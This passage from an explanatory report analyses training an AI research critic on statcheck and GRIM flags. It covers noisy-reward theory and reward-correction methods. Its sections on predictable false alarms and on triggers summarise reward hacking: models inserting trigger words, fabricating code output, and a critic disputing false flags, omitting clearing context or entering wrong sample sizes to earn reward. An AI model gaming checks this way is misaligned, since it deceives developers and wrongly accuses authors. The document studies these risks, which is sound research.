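| F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001 | F should be 12.03 | Yes, p is below .001 | Slip for most readers, possibly material in a meta-analysis |
| t(18) = 2.09, p < .05 | p is .051 | Not at the .05 threshold | Depends on the role of the test |

The wrong sign in the F(1, 68) result is easy to grade because the effect is significant either way and the evidence is the same, whether or not this was the paper's most important test.

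The misplaced decimal point misleads only readers who use the printed F, such as in a meta-analysis. In a simple comparison of three groups, the correct value means that group membership explains about 30% of the variation in scores, while the printed value implies about 4%. Statcheck would also report a decision error here but not in the F(1, 68) result, although most readers could ignore both inconsistencies.

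The t(18) result is the hardest to classify. If it compares the groups' ages before the experiment, the error is a slip. If it is the only evidence for the effect claimed in the abstract, then that effect is not significant by the paper's own standard, and it is reasonable to call the flaw material. Even then, the correction barely changes the strength of the evidence. A grader could record the corrected p-value and the affected sentence alongside the grade, so that readers who don't treat .05 as a strict boundary can judge for themselves.

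## What does the theory of noisy labels predict for a reward built from flags?

The theory of noisy labels implies that raw flags can't teach a research critic to tell a real error from a benign discrepancy, even though statcheck is an excellent checker by the theory's main measure. A developer might still hope to train on raw flags, because deciding which ones matter takes time and judgement. Under certain conditions, the theory does predict that training on an imperfect reward will help. If the critic earns the reward more often for real errors than for false accusations, training should still improve it, only more slowly.

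### A reward with random errors

Let r be the raw flag reward for a critic's claim that a result contains an error, and let y be 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under class-conditional noise, the chance that r differs from y depends only on y. A wrong claim gets the reward with probability α, the false-positive rate, and a right claim fails to get it with probability β, the false-negative rate. For example, a wrong claim about a one-tailed test has the same chance of a reward as a wrong claim about any other sound result.

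A right claim therefore earns 1 − β on average and a wrong claim earns α. The difference between them is 1 − α − β, which is the Youden index J, so the average reward is

E[r | y] = α + J × y.

The constant α does not affect what the critic learns, because training algorithms usually subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward of the critic's other attempts. If a share q of the critic's claims are right, the average reward is α + Jq. Subtracting this leaves J(1 − q) for a right claim and −Jq for a wrong one. A perfect reward would leave 1 − q and −q, so the noise multiplies both by J.

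For example, suppose α is 10% and β is 20%, so J is 0.7, and half of the critic's claims are right. Right claims get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong claims get 0.1, so the baseline is 0.45. Relative to the baseline, right claims get +0.35 and wrong claims get −0.35, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 without label noise. Training still pushes the critic in the right direction, but only 70% as strongly.

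This model of noise comes from research on classification. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) studied programs that learn to sort items into two classes from labels that have been randomly flipped, with a different flip probability for each class. They showed how to estimate, without bias, the penalty a program would have received under the true labels. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) restates their formula, which divides by one minus the sum of the two flip probabilities, which equals J. Wang, Liu and Li applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2020 to correct "perturbed rewards" in control tasks, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

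### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether noise only slows training or can also reverse its outcome. They analysed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

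In the simplest version of their analysis, each answer is either good or bad, and p is the probability that the model gives a bad one. On average, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is positive, bad answers die out. When J is zero, the model drifts without getting better or worse on average. When J is negative, bad answers take over.

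The equation also implies that training only strengthens answers the model already gives sometimes. At p = 1 nothing changes, however good the checker is, so the reward will not make a critic detect a kind of error that it never detected before.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They ran each program against a set of tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. After 1,410 training steps, they measured how many new problems the model solved at the first attempt:

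| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The model improved whenever J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was just below zero. Noise alone may have caused a smaller collapse. Rad and colleagues note that a failing model may write longer answers, and the software gives no reward to answers over the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

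The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to the long-run behaviour of their equation, but that behaviour implies the opposite, because bad answers disappear faster when the checker never rejects a good one.

The σ in the equation offers a better explanation. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the problems. At that success rate, a checker that misses 70% of good answers but has no false positives rewards about 4% of attempts, all of them good. A checker with a 70% false-positive rate and no misses rewards 74% of attempts, most of them bad. Dividing by σ gives more weight to the rare, reliable rewards. By this calculation, training starts at 52% of its noise-free speed with misses only, and at 23% with false positives only. A new research critic is in a similar position to the untrained model, because most results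 are sound and most of its early claims will be wrong.

The experiment supports the claim about direction better than the claim that noise never changes the final outcome. All the noisy runs ended below the noise-free one, and Rad and colleagues say that 1,410 steps are too few to show whether the gap would close. They also switched off a penalty that many developers use to keep a model close to its starting version. With that penalty, their equation predicts that training settles at a mix of good and bad answers whose proportions depend on J, so more training would not close the gap.

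A positive J doesn't guarantee success in practice either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers in reinforcement learning. In one, by Lv and colleagues, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it scored without noise. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

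### Two ways to correct the reward

If a developer knows the error rates, the noise has a simple remedy on paper. Cai and colleagues derived two corrections and tested both. Their **backward correction** solves the equation for the average reward to recover y:

corrected reward = (r − α) / J.

With the rates from the earlier example, 10% and 20%, a flagged claim gets a reward of (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 1.29 and an unflagged claim gets (0 − 0.1) / 0.7 = −0.14. A right claim has an 80% chance of the higher reward, so its reward averages 1. A wrong claim has a 10% chance, so its reward averages 0. The gap between the two rewards is 1/J, so as J gets close to zero, the rewards become very large and the training signal becomes erratic.

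The **forward correction** avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies each training update by

weight = β if r = 1, and β − 1 if r = 0.

In the example, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. For right claims they average to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so training does not directly change how likely these claims are. For wrong claims they average to 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Training makes wrong claims less likely, and the probability they lose goes to right claims.

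Cai and colleagues added an appeals step to estimate β during training. Their main checker used fixed rules to compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference, and it often rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. They sent a random 10% of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that judges answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 appeals. That suggests about 100 of the 600 rejections were wrong, so β is about 100 / (100 + 400) = 20%. In one run, TinyV overturned 27% of appeals.

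The estimate assumes that TinyV's verdicts are right and that the main checker accepts almost no wrong answers. The second assumption is reasonable for a strict answer checker but not for statcheck. Among the results that statcheck can read, false flags are the main problem, so a developer would have to check a sample of the flags instead of the unflagged results.

### How well the corrections worked

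In their first experiments, Cai and colleagues added artificial noise at the same rates of 10% and 20%. Both corrections brought most models close to the performance of noise-free training. They also prevented damage to other skills. A Llama model's accuracy on a set of grade-school science questions fell from 73.9% before training to 43.9% after uncorrected noisy training. With the corrections, it scored 73.8% and 74.2%.

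The forward correction was robust to wrong estimates of β. The backward correction performed worse when Cai and colleagues gave it error rates that were too high, because this made its denominator too small.

They then made the noise depend on the format of the answer. The checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and wrongly accepted 20% of incorrect answers in every format. A small Qwen model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics tests before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. The corrections still helped when their main assumption was false. But because J was at least 0.35 for every format, the simple theory predicts that uncorrected training would also improve the model, and it made the model worse.

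With the real errors of the rule-based checker, the gains were smaller. The averages on the same six tests were:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
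| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction improved on the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts per problem, two of the four models did slightly worse with the correction than with the plain checker. Rewarding the answers that the plain checker rejected but TinyV accepted, without the correction, beat the plain checker for only one model.

Some of the gain from the corrections may come from dropping GRPO's usual normalization rather than from knowing the error rates. The backward correction subtracts a constant from the raw reward and divides the result by another constant. The forward weight is also the raw reward minus a constant. GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel both corrections completely. Cai and colleagues point this out and apply their corrections without that normalization,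 so their corrected runs differ from ordinary GRPO in both the correction and the normalization.

### Why statcheck looks like an excellent checker

The validity study's default counts (26 of 651 sound results flagged, none of 34 readable errors missed) give a J of 0.96. If the noise were class-conditional, the training signal would have 96% of its full strength. None of the noisy rewards that Rad and colleagues tried had a J close to 0.96.

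The estimate is somewhat uncertain because it rests on only 34 errors. Missing none of them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%, which would lower J to 0.86. J falls much further if the critic can also object to results that statcheck can't read. Böschen cites Schmidt's estimate that the program catches only 52% of all errors, which implies a J of about 0.50, still well above zero.

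And yet 43% of the flags were false. J doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on the two error rates and not on how rare real errors are. It can stay high even when hardly any flags mark what the developer is looking for. Suppose the developer rewards all 60 flags from the validity study:

| What the developer wants the critic to find | Flags that mark it | α | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
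| Any reporting error, strict criteria | 52 of 60 | 1.3% | 0.99 | 87% |
| Any reporting error, ordinary criteria | 34 of 60 | 4.0% | 0.96 | 57% |
| Real decision errors | 8 of 60 | 7.7% | 0.92 | 13% |

From the first row to the last, precision drops by 74 percentage points, while J drops by only 0.07. A developer who followed Rad and colleagues' advice to measure J early would find nothing to worry about in any of these cases.

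### Among flagged results, J is zero

The value of 0.96 measures how well flags separate errors from sound results across all 685 results. A critic that has learned to find flagged results has the narrower task of identifying which of the 60 flags are real errors. The following argument about that task is derived from the definitions above and is not a published finding.

Every flagged result pays 1. Among flagged results, a right claim therefore always earns the reward, so β is 0. But a wrong claim always earns it too, so α is 1, and

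J = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.

Suppose the critic writes four reviews of a paper in which statcheck has flagged two results. One flagged result is a proper one-tailed test and the other is a real error. Two reviews object to the one-tailed test and two to the error:

| Objection | Raw reward | After subtracting the average | True reward | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tailed test | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
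| One-tailed test | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Real error | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Real error | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |

The true reward would teach the critic to stop objecting to the one-tailed test, but the raw reward gives all four reviews the same score, so the critic learns nothing from comparing them. This differs slightly from the J = 0 run in Rad and colleagues' experiment, where the rewards were random and still changed the model, though in no consistent direction.

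J is also zero among unflagged results, because the reward for all of them is zero. The whole 0.96 comes from the difference between flagged and unflagged results, so the critic can learn only that difference from the reward.

The value of J also changes during training. The α that matters for the reward is the share of the critic's wrong claims that earn it, which equals 4% only if the critic picks sound results without regard to flags. As the critic gets better at finding flagged results, more of its wrong claims land on the 26 false alarms. The table below applies this to the validity study's 685 results, assuming that the critic never learns to distinguish between flags:

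| Share of claims about flagged results | Wrong claims that earn the reward (α) | J | Claims that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (random claims) | 4% | 0.96 | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.70 | 28% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.20 | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 57% |

If a critic started with random objections, training it on raw flags would raise the share of its objections that are right from 5% to 57%. But it would then be no better than statcheck, which the developer already has. A critic that objected only to the 34 real errors would also earn 1 per claim, so the reward gives no incentive to improve further. If the developer added up the rewards over all claims instead of averaging them, objecting to everything statcheck flags would even earn more than objecting only to the real errors (60 versus 34).

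### Why the corrections don't help here

When applied to statcheck, the backward correction still rewards a false alarm as much as a real error. With α at 4% and β at zero, a flagged claim gets exactly 1, the same as before, and an unflagged claim gets −0.04. The correction is unbiased over the 651 sound results as a group. If the critic objected to each of them once, it would gain 26 points from the false alarms and lose 26 points on the other 625. The forward correction also treats all flags alike, giving every flagged claim a weight of 0 and every unflagged claim a weight of −1.

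Both corrections need error rates that the developer knows, that stay stable during training, and that depend only on whether the claim is right. Statcheck's rates vary between fields, so they are hard to know in advance. J's fall from 0.96 to zero shows that they also change as the critic improves. And they depend on more than whether the claim is right, because Statcheck falsely flags one-tailed tests and corrected p-values far more often than other sound results.

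Cai and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation. Their formulas leave a bias if the checker's mistakes depend on features of an answer that the model can influence, so they recommend improving the checker as well. Their format experiment shows that a correction can still work despite some dependence of this kind. But Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and colleagues in which the training labels were wrong in the same way as the model's own answers, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

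Better estimates of the rates would not solve the problem for flags. Suppose a developer has someone check a random sample of flags and learns that 43% are false. The developer could then set the reward for each flag to 0.57 instead of 1. That would be sensible if the critic could also earn rewards for other kinds of criticism, because flags would no longer be overvalued relative to them. But the false flag on the one-tailed test would still earn the same reward as the flag on the real error.

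No formula that uses only r can separate the two cases, because r is 1 in both. Telling them apart requires the sentence stating a directional prediction, the note about a correction, or the data behind the result.

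## What would a critic learn if the false alarms are predictable?

The context that would show a flag to be false also helps to predict false flags. In the validity study, all 26 false flags under the ordinary criteria came from Huynh-Feldt corrections, one-tailed tests or results reported as "p = .000". The false-positive rate of 4% therefore averages a rate of zero for most sound results in this sample with a much higher rate for a few recognizable kinds.

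GRIM's false alarms have recognizable causes too. They are more likely when a score averages several questions or when some participants skipped a question. Damaged files cause clusters of false alarms, because a fault in one publisher's files can affect every article converted from them. A research critic can see signs of many of these causes in the paper, such as the words "repeated measures", a directional hypothesis, or a sentence about averaging three ratings.

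### Learning the checker instead of the truth

Let x stand for everything the critic can read about a result. The average raw flag reward for objecting to that result is

E[r | x] = π(x)(1 − β(x)) + (1 − π(x))α(x),

where π(x) is the chance that a result with these features contains a real error, and α(x) and β(x) are the program's false-positive and false-negative rates for such results. A useful critic would object where π(x) is high. The raw reward also pays it to object where α(x) is high.

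Suppose that 5% of results contain an error, whatever the type of test, and that the program flags every error. Suppose also that its false-positive rate is 1% for ordinary t-tests and 80% for corrected repeated-measures tests reported with the original degrees of freedom. These rates are invented for illustration. The average reward for objecting to a random t-test is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06, and for a random corrected test it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81. The second reward is more than 13 times as large, although both objections are equally likely to be right.

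A critic could learn to predict the false alarms without recomputing any p-values. Noticing the name Greenhouse-Geisser is probably easier for a language model than calculating the tail of an F distribution, so the critic may learn that shortcut first. It would also learn what the program can't read, since reporting an error in a table, for example, would usually earn no reward.

### Three habits that raw flags reward

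The first habit is targeting papers that use correction procedures. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt quotes a statcheck report that found 86 results in one paper and flagged 18 of them. A critic that objected to random results in that paper would be rewarded 21% of the time, compared with 9.7% in the large psychology survey. But only four of the 18 flags were real errors, or 4.7% of the paper's results, which is about the same share as in the validity study.

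Training would reinforce the objections that earn more reward, and the critic would learn to associate them with whatever features the flagged papers share. After enough updates, it might treat any mention of a statistical correction as a sign of bad statistics. The reward would not counteract this, because papers that leave out a necessary correction tend to pass the consistency check.

The second habit is reporting trivial mismatches. A critic can earn a reward for "p = .000" just by finding that string, but it earns nothing for finding a serious flaw in the study's design, because statcheck cannot flag it. A critic that divides its effort between the two will move towards the small, certain rewards. If the developer adds up the rewards for each review, the critic will list every mismatch it can find.

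The third habit is leaving out context that would clear the authors. Suppose the critic writes four reviews of Schmidt's example, F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053. Two say that the p-value is wrong. The other two mention the Greenhouse-Geisser correction and conclude that the p-value is probably right. The raw rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so after subtracting the average, the wrong reviews get +0.5 and the right ones get −0.5. J is −1 here, and training pushes the critic towards calling the p-value wrong.

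A fifth review might mention the correction and still call the p-value wrong. It would earn the same reward as a review that only calls the p-value wrong, so the critic has no incentive to keep the sentence about the correction. If the software that compares claims with flags mistakes that sentence for a withdrawal of the claim, the critic loses the reward.

### When a model can trigger the error itself

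Experiments in mathematics show that models learn habits of this kind, although their severity varies widely. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on some other feature of the question or answer, so a model may learn to trigger or avoid it.

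They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the correct answers were known, they could start with a perfect checker and add one type of error at a time. After 500 training steps, they tested the models on 500 new sums:

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
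| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage, and the models learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of calculations that were otherwise mostly sound, but when it was "python", they wrote computer code and made up its output. In one example, the model gave −33.054 as the answer to the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

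Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain the trigger t.

Here A* is how far an answer's reward from a perfect checker would be above or below the average for that question, in standard deviations. C is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than others, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

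| Phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | C | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have nearly the same C, but only the more common one led the model to repeat its instructions instead of solving the sum. The rarer phrase disappeared during training because answers containing it were usually worse. So a trigger does harm only if it is common enough at the start of training for the model to receive the false reward repeatedly.

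For a research critic, the equivalent of a trigger is an objection to a flagged result. In the validity sample, 57% of these objections are right. A critic that objects at random and is right 5% of the time would therefore do better by objecting to flagged results. That resembles the "Certainly" case, in which the model improves and then gets stuck. But a critic that is already right 80% of the time would get worse if it objected to everything statcheck flags. Egashira's team saw something similar when they started from a more capable, instruction-tuned model. Rewarding near misses lowered its accuracy at all but the strictest tolerance, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers. Because the model never wrote the word "python", the rule rewarding that word did not harm it.

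Models also learn a false reward more easily when it is reliable. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models no longer exploited the rule. Statcheck's consistency is part of its appeal as a reward, but it also means that a critic can reliably earn the reward by repeating the same false alarm.

The researchers also tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps mostly rescued the models that had got stuck, but only slowed the "python" collapse. Using it every second step prevented the collapse, though the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

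A critic judging a single result can't make that compromise. A model can write "Certainly" and still get the sum right, but a critic that objects to a correct one-tailed test is wrong. Occasional checks by a trusted grader would have to make the critic give up the false objection even though the raw reward on all the other steps still rewarded it.

### Why leaky software tests did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors in a widely used set of programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. An expanded version adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained copies of the same small model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding some copies for passing the original tests and others for passing the added ones.

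The original tests gave an average training reward 8.37 points higher than the stricter ones. When Zhang used the stricter tests to score the models from both groups on new tasks, their scores differed by 0.20 points, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75. The leaky original tests made the model look better during training but had little measurable effect on its ability.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and judged about 48% to be genuinely wrong. The others failed for reasons such as mistakes in the stricter tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed at about 15% throughout training, and it did not grow when Zhang extended the training of two other models to 800 steps. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training had apparently not taught the models a new way to earn false rewards.

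This may be because the errors had little in common. On the task with the largest persistent group of false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another. No single word or method would fool the tests on every task. Statcheck's false alarms are more uniform, so a critic that learns to object to corrected F tests can use the same objection in thousands of papers. That makes them more like "Certainly" and "python" than like the false positives from Zhang's tests.

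The errors were still easy to locate in advance. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. The results predicted which tasks would later give false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks that this audit marked as leaky, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others, a difference that an average error rate would not show.

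All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so a stronger model might find patterns that these did not.

### Exploitability matters more than the error rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review of 58 studies that a checker's error rate predicts the damage less well than whether the model can find and reproduce the error. In one of the studies, a model trained against a language-model judge learned to give generic openings that the judge accepted, and eventually 94% of its answers were "Thought Process:". Random flips did far less harm to the Qwen model that Lv and colleagues trained.

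Some errors are tied to the question, so the model can't trigger them by changing its answer. In the study where the forward correction failed, Zhu and colleagues created such errors by replacing correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Of the remedies tried, only rechecking the references helped.

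The question also applies to false flags, because statcheck flags a corrected F test regardless of what the critic writes about it. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has tested the forward or backward correction against errors that a model can exploit. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, because their distinction between random and systematic errors comes from a single controlled study by Egashira, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

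*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers, likewise argues that developers need to know the pattern of errors as well as their rate. It finds errors without human graders by rewriting a correct answer in an equivalent form and seeing whether the checker wrongly rejects it. The same method would work on statcheck, which flags a corrected F test reported with the original degrees of freedom but passes the same test reported with the corrected ones.

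### What a critic can control

A critic can't add a Greenhouse-Geisser correction to a published paper. This is an important difference from the arithmetic experiments, where the models wrote the trigger words themselves. But a critic may be able to choose which results to discuss, which papers to read, or which numbers to enter into a check. Each choice gives it another way to collect false rewards:

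| What the critic chooses | How it can earn false rewards | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only its verdict on a given result | By predicting the flag | It imitates the checker, including its mistakes |
| Which results in a given paper to dispute | By disputing every flagged result | It gets stuck at the precision of the flags |
| Which papers to review | By seeking out papers with many false alarms | Its precision falls below the checker's average |
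| Which numbers to enter into the check | By creating flags for correct results | Its judgement could collapse |

These outcomes are inferences from the experiments above and from calculations based on the flag counts. In the first set-up, a critic that imitated statcheck perfectly would give the right verdict on 659 of the validity study's 685 results. The damage is limited because the critic would be wrong only about the 26 results that statcheck also gets wrong. In the second set-up, a critic's precision would be about 57% on that sample, but only 22% on Schmidt's paper with 18 flags.

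The effect of letting a critic choose its papers depends on whether the developer rewards it with the average per claim or the total per paper. A critic that predicts flags perfectly and receives the average gets 1 on every paper with at least one flag, so it has no reason to prefer one of these papers to another. If it receives the total, it gets 18 times as much for a paper with 18 flags as for a paper with one. A critic that still predicts flags imperfectly also has a reason to prefer papers where they are common, even if it receives the average. With total rewards or imperfect prediction, the critic would increasingly choose papers like Schmidt's two, where most flags were false alarms.

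The last set-up is the most dangerous because the published paper no longer fixes the numbers being tested. Statcheck extracts its own numbers, but a critic that supplies the inputs for GRIM can make a correct mean look impossible. For example, 28 answers that add to 145 have a mean of 5.18, which passes GRIM with the correct sample size but fails if the critic enters 27 or 29. Rewarding every failed test would reinforce careless errors in the sample size, and the critic could learn to make them on purpose.

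### The closest experiment with a research critic

No published experiment appears to have trained a research critic on statcheck or GRIM flags, so the argument against doing so relies on analogy. Recent systems for training AI reviewers use other rewards. *ProReviewer* (2026) combines rule-based rewards for valid steps, complete reviews and matching scores with a language model's judgement of quality. *REM-CTX* (2026) rewards overall quality, a suitable format, and agreement with information about the reviewed paper's figures and novelty.

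The closest comparison comes from Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, who trained a small model to criticize papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. One part of the reward measured how many of the critic's points were both correct and important, according to two language models. The other part measured how many known good criticisms the review covered. They then removed or weakened parts of the reward and trained the critic again:

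| Reward | Points that were correct and important | Known good criticisms covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.0% | 25.6% |
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| No check for correctness | 13.1% | 53.0% |
| Weak check for correctness | 20.4% | 33.6% |
| No check for importance | 52.8% | 35.2% |

Without a check for correctness, the critic still found as many of the known criticisms, but it also made far more bad ones, and its precision ended up lower than before reinforcement learning. Precision was hardly better with the weak check, whose verdicts had almost no correlation with those of GPT-5.4, which graded the final reviews. The experiment shows that a critic readily learns to make false objections when the reward fails to penalize them. It does not show that raw Statcheck flags would do the same damage, because Statcheck is much more accurate on the results it can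 read than this weak check was.

Evidence that a critic would learn to report trivial points is mixed. Removing the check for importance from the reward did not reduce precision, even though trivial points counted against precision. But the rest of the reward still encouraged the critic to cover important criticisms, which a raw flag reward does not do.

Even with the full reward, complaints about inconsistent notation or equations rose from 0.3% to 9.5% of the critic's points, although they were 25 percentage points less likely to be correct than its other points. In one of them, the critic proposed a correction identical to the original equation. Ryu and colleagues did not investigate why these complaints became more common, and they trained each version of the critic only once.

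The critic's wording also changed. The phrase "can you", used to request more evidence, appeared in none of its points before reinforcement learning and in 72% of them afterwards. Points with this phrase were more likely to be correct, perhaps because requesting evidence makes a weaker claim than alleging an error. A raw flag reward would instead encourage accusations, since asking whether the authors applied a correction gets no reward unless the scoring software counts the question as a claim of error.

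## Can language models read the context and explain a flag away?

Many false flags arise because the consistency check ignores information in the paper. The method section may describe a directional hypothesis, or a table note may say how many people skipped a question. A language model can read these passages, but it is probably worse than ordinary software at calculating the tail of an F distribution. Some developers therefore have the model extract the type of test, its direction, any correction and the sample size, then use ordinary code for the arithmetic.

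### A version of statcheck that reads the text

Pleunes built two programs of this kind in 2025, one for statcheck's calculations and one for GRIM's. His report is a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, not a peer-reviewed paper, but it includes the prompts and much of the output, so readers can check many of its claims.

His statcheck script converts an article to text and cuts it into segments of 500 words that overlap by eight words. It sends each segment to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For every test, the model has to return eight values:

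- the type of test
- the first and second degrees of freedom
- the test statistic
- the sign before the p-value ("=", "<" or ">")
- the p-value
- epsilon (ε), if the text mentions a Huynh-Feldt correction
- whether the test was one-tailed or two-tailed

The prompt tells the model to assume a test is two-tailed unless the text explicitly says otherwise. Python code then applies any correction, calculates the range of possible p-values and compares it with the reported one. The script analyses each article three times and keeps the most frequent output. Analysing 48 articles this way cost $0.90.

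Pleunes tested the script on 40 of the 48 articles from the 2017 validity study of statcheck. The script and the hand-coded file had 805 results in common, and the script flagged 64 of them. By his main count, 53 flags were right and 11 were wrong. Seven of the 11 wrong flags were for results reported as "p = .000". Strict criteria treat these results as errors, which makes 60 flags right and four wrong.

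The model misread the sign before the p-value in three of the four remaining cases. In one article, the script recorded F(5, 114) = 2.77 with "p < .021". The recomputed p-value is between .02103 and .02142, so the result fails the check with "<" but passes with "=".

In the fourth case, the model had treated a one-tailed test as two-tailed. The reported result was t(14) = 2.0, p < .03, but the two-tailed p-value is at least .0596. The one-tailed p-value is half of that, .0298, which fits the reported result.

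The script also missed one real error because of a bug in the code. Python shortened a test statistic of 4.00 to 4.0, which made the allowance for rounding too wide.

### What the model did and didn't explain

The main count of 53 includes ten results with Huynh-Feldt corrections, which the thesis's own appendix lists as false flags. The validity study treated such results as errors only under its strict criteria. Moving them to the other column gives a fairer comparison with that study's ordinary criteria:

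| What counts as an error besides a wrong p-value | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 43 | 21 | 67% |
| Uncorrected degrees of freedom beside a corrected p-value | 53 | 11 | 83% |
| The same, plus "p = .000" | 60 | 4 | 94% |

Depending on its setting, the original statcheck had a precision of 57% or 60% under the ordinary criteria and 87% or 98% under the strict ones. The model therefore did not clearly improve precision.

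It did help with one-tailed tests. Statcheck's keyword search avoids most false flags on these tests, but it missed five real errors in the validity study. Pleunes's script raised one false flag on a one-tailed test and, as far as anyone can tell, missed no errors through its handling of such tests. He notes that some mistakes about direction would go unnoticed, because a p-value can be consistent under both the one-tailed and two-tailed readings.

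The script did not clear any of the ten flags caused by Huynh-Feldt corrections, even though it includes code for this correction. The code needs a value of ε, which the model can supply only if that value appears in the segment it is reading. A sentence in the method section will often be thousands of words away from the results it applies to, and some articles may never report ε. Seven of the ten flags came from a single article, and Pleunes says that corrected tests were too rare in his sample to show how well the script handles them.

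### Why the comparison with statcheck is uneven

The script's detection rate was 98.4%, compared with 61.2% for the original statcheck, but the script's rate excludes articles and results that counted against statcheck. Pleunes left out eight articles because their HTML versions lacked tables that contained results. He also removed 51 results that did not belong in the hand-coded file, most of them because they had no p-value.

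Even if the script had found nothing in the eight missing articles, its 805 results would be 72% of the original 1,120, still more than the 685 that statcheck found. Pleunes makes this argument but adds that a proper comparison would require running both programs on the same complete articles.

The hand-coded file also leaves out results reported as nonsignificant, so the test can't show whether the model would recognise a correction that raised a p-value above .05.

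### Why GRIM was harder

For GRIM, Pleunes gave the larger GPT-4o 1,000-word segments that overlapped by 200 words. The model had to find each mean, decide whether it came from whole-number answers, match it with a sample size, and briefly justify applying GRIM.

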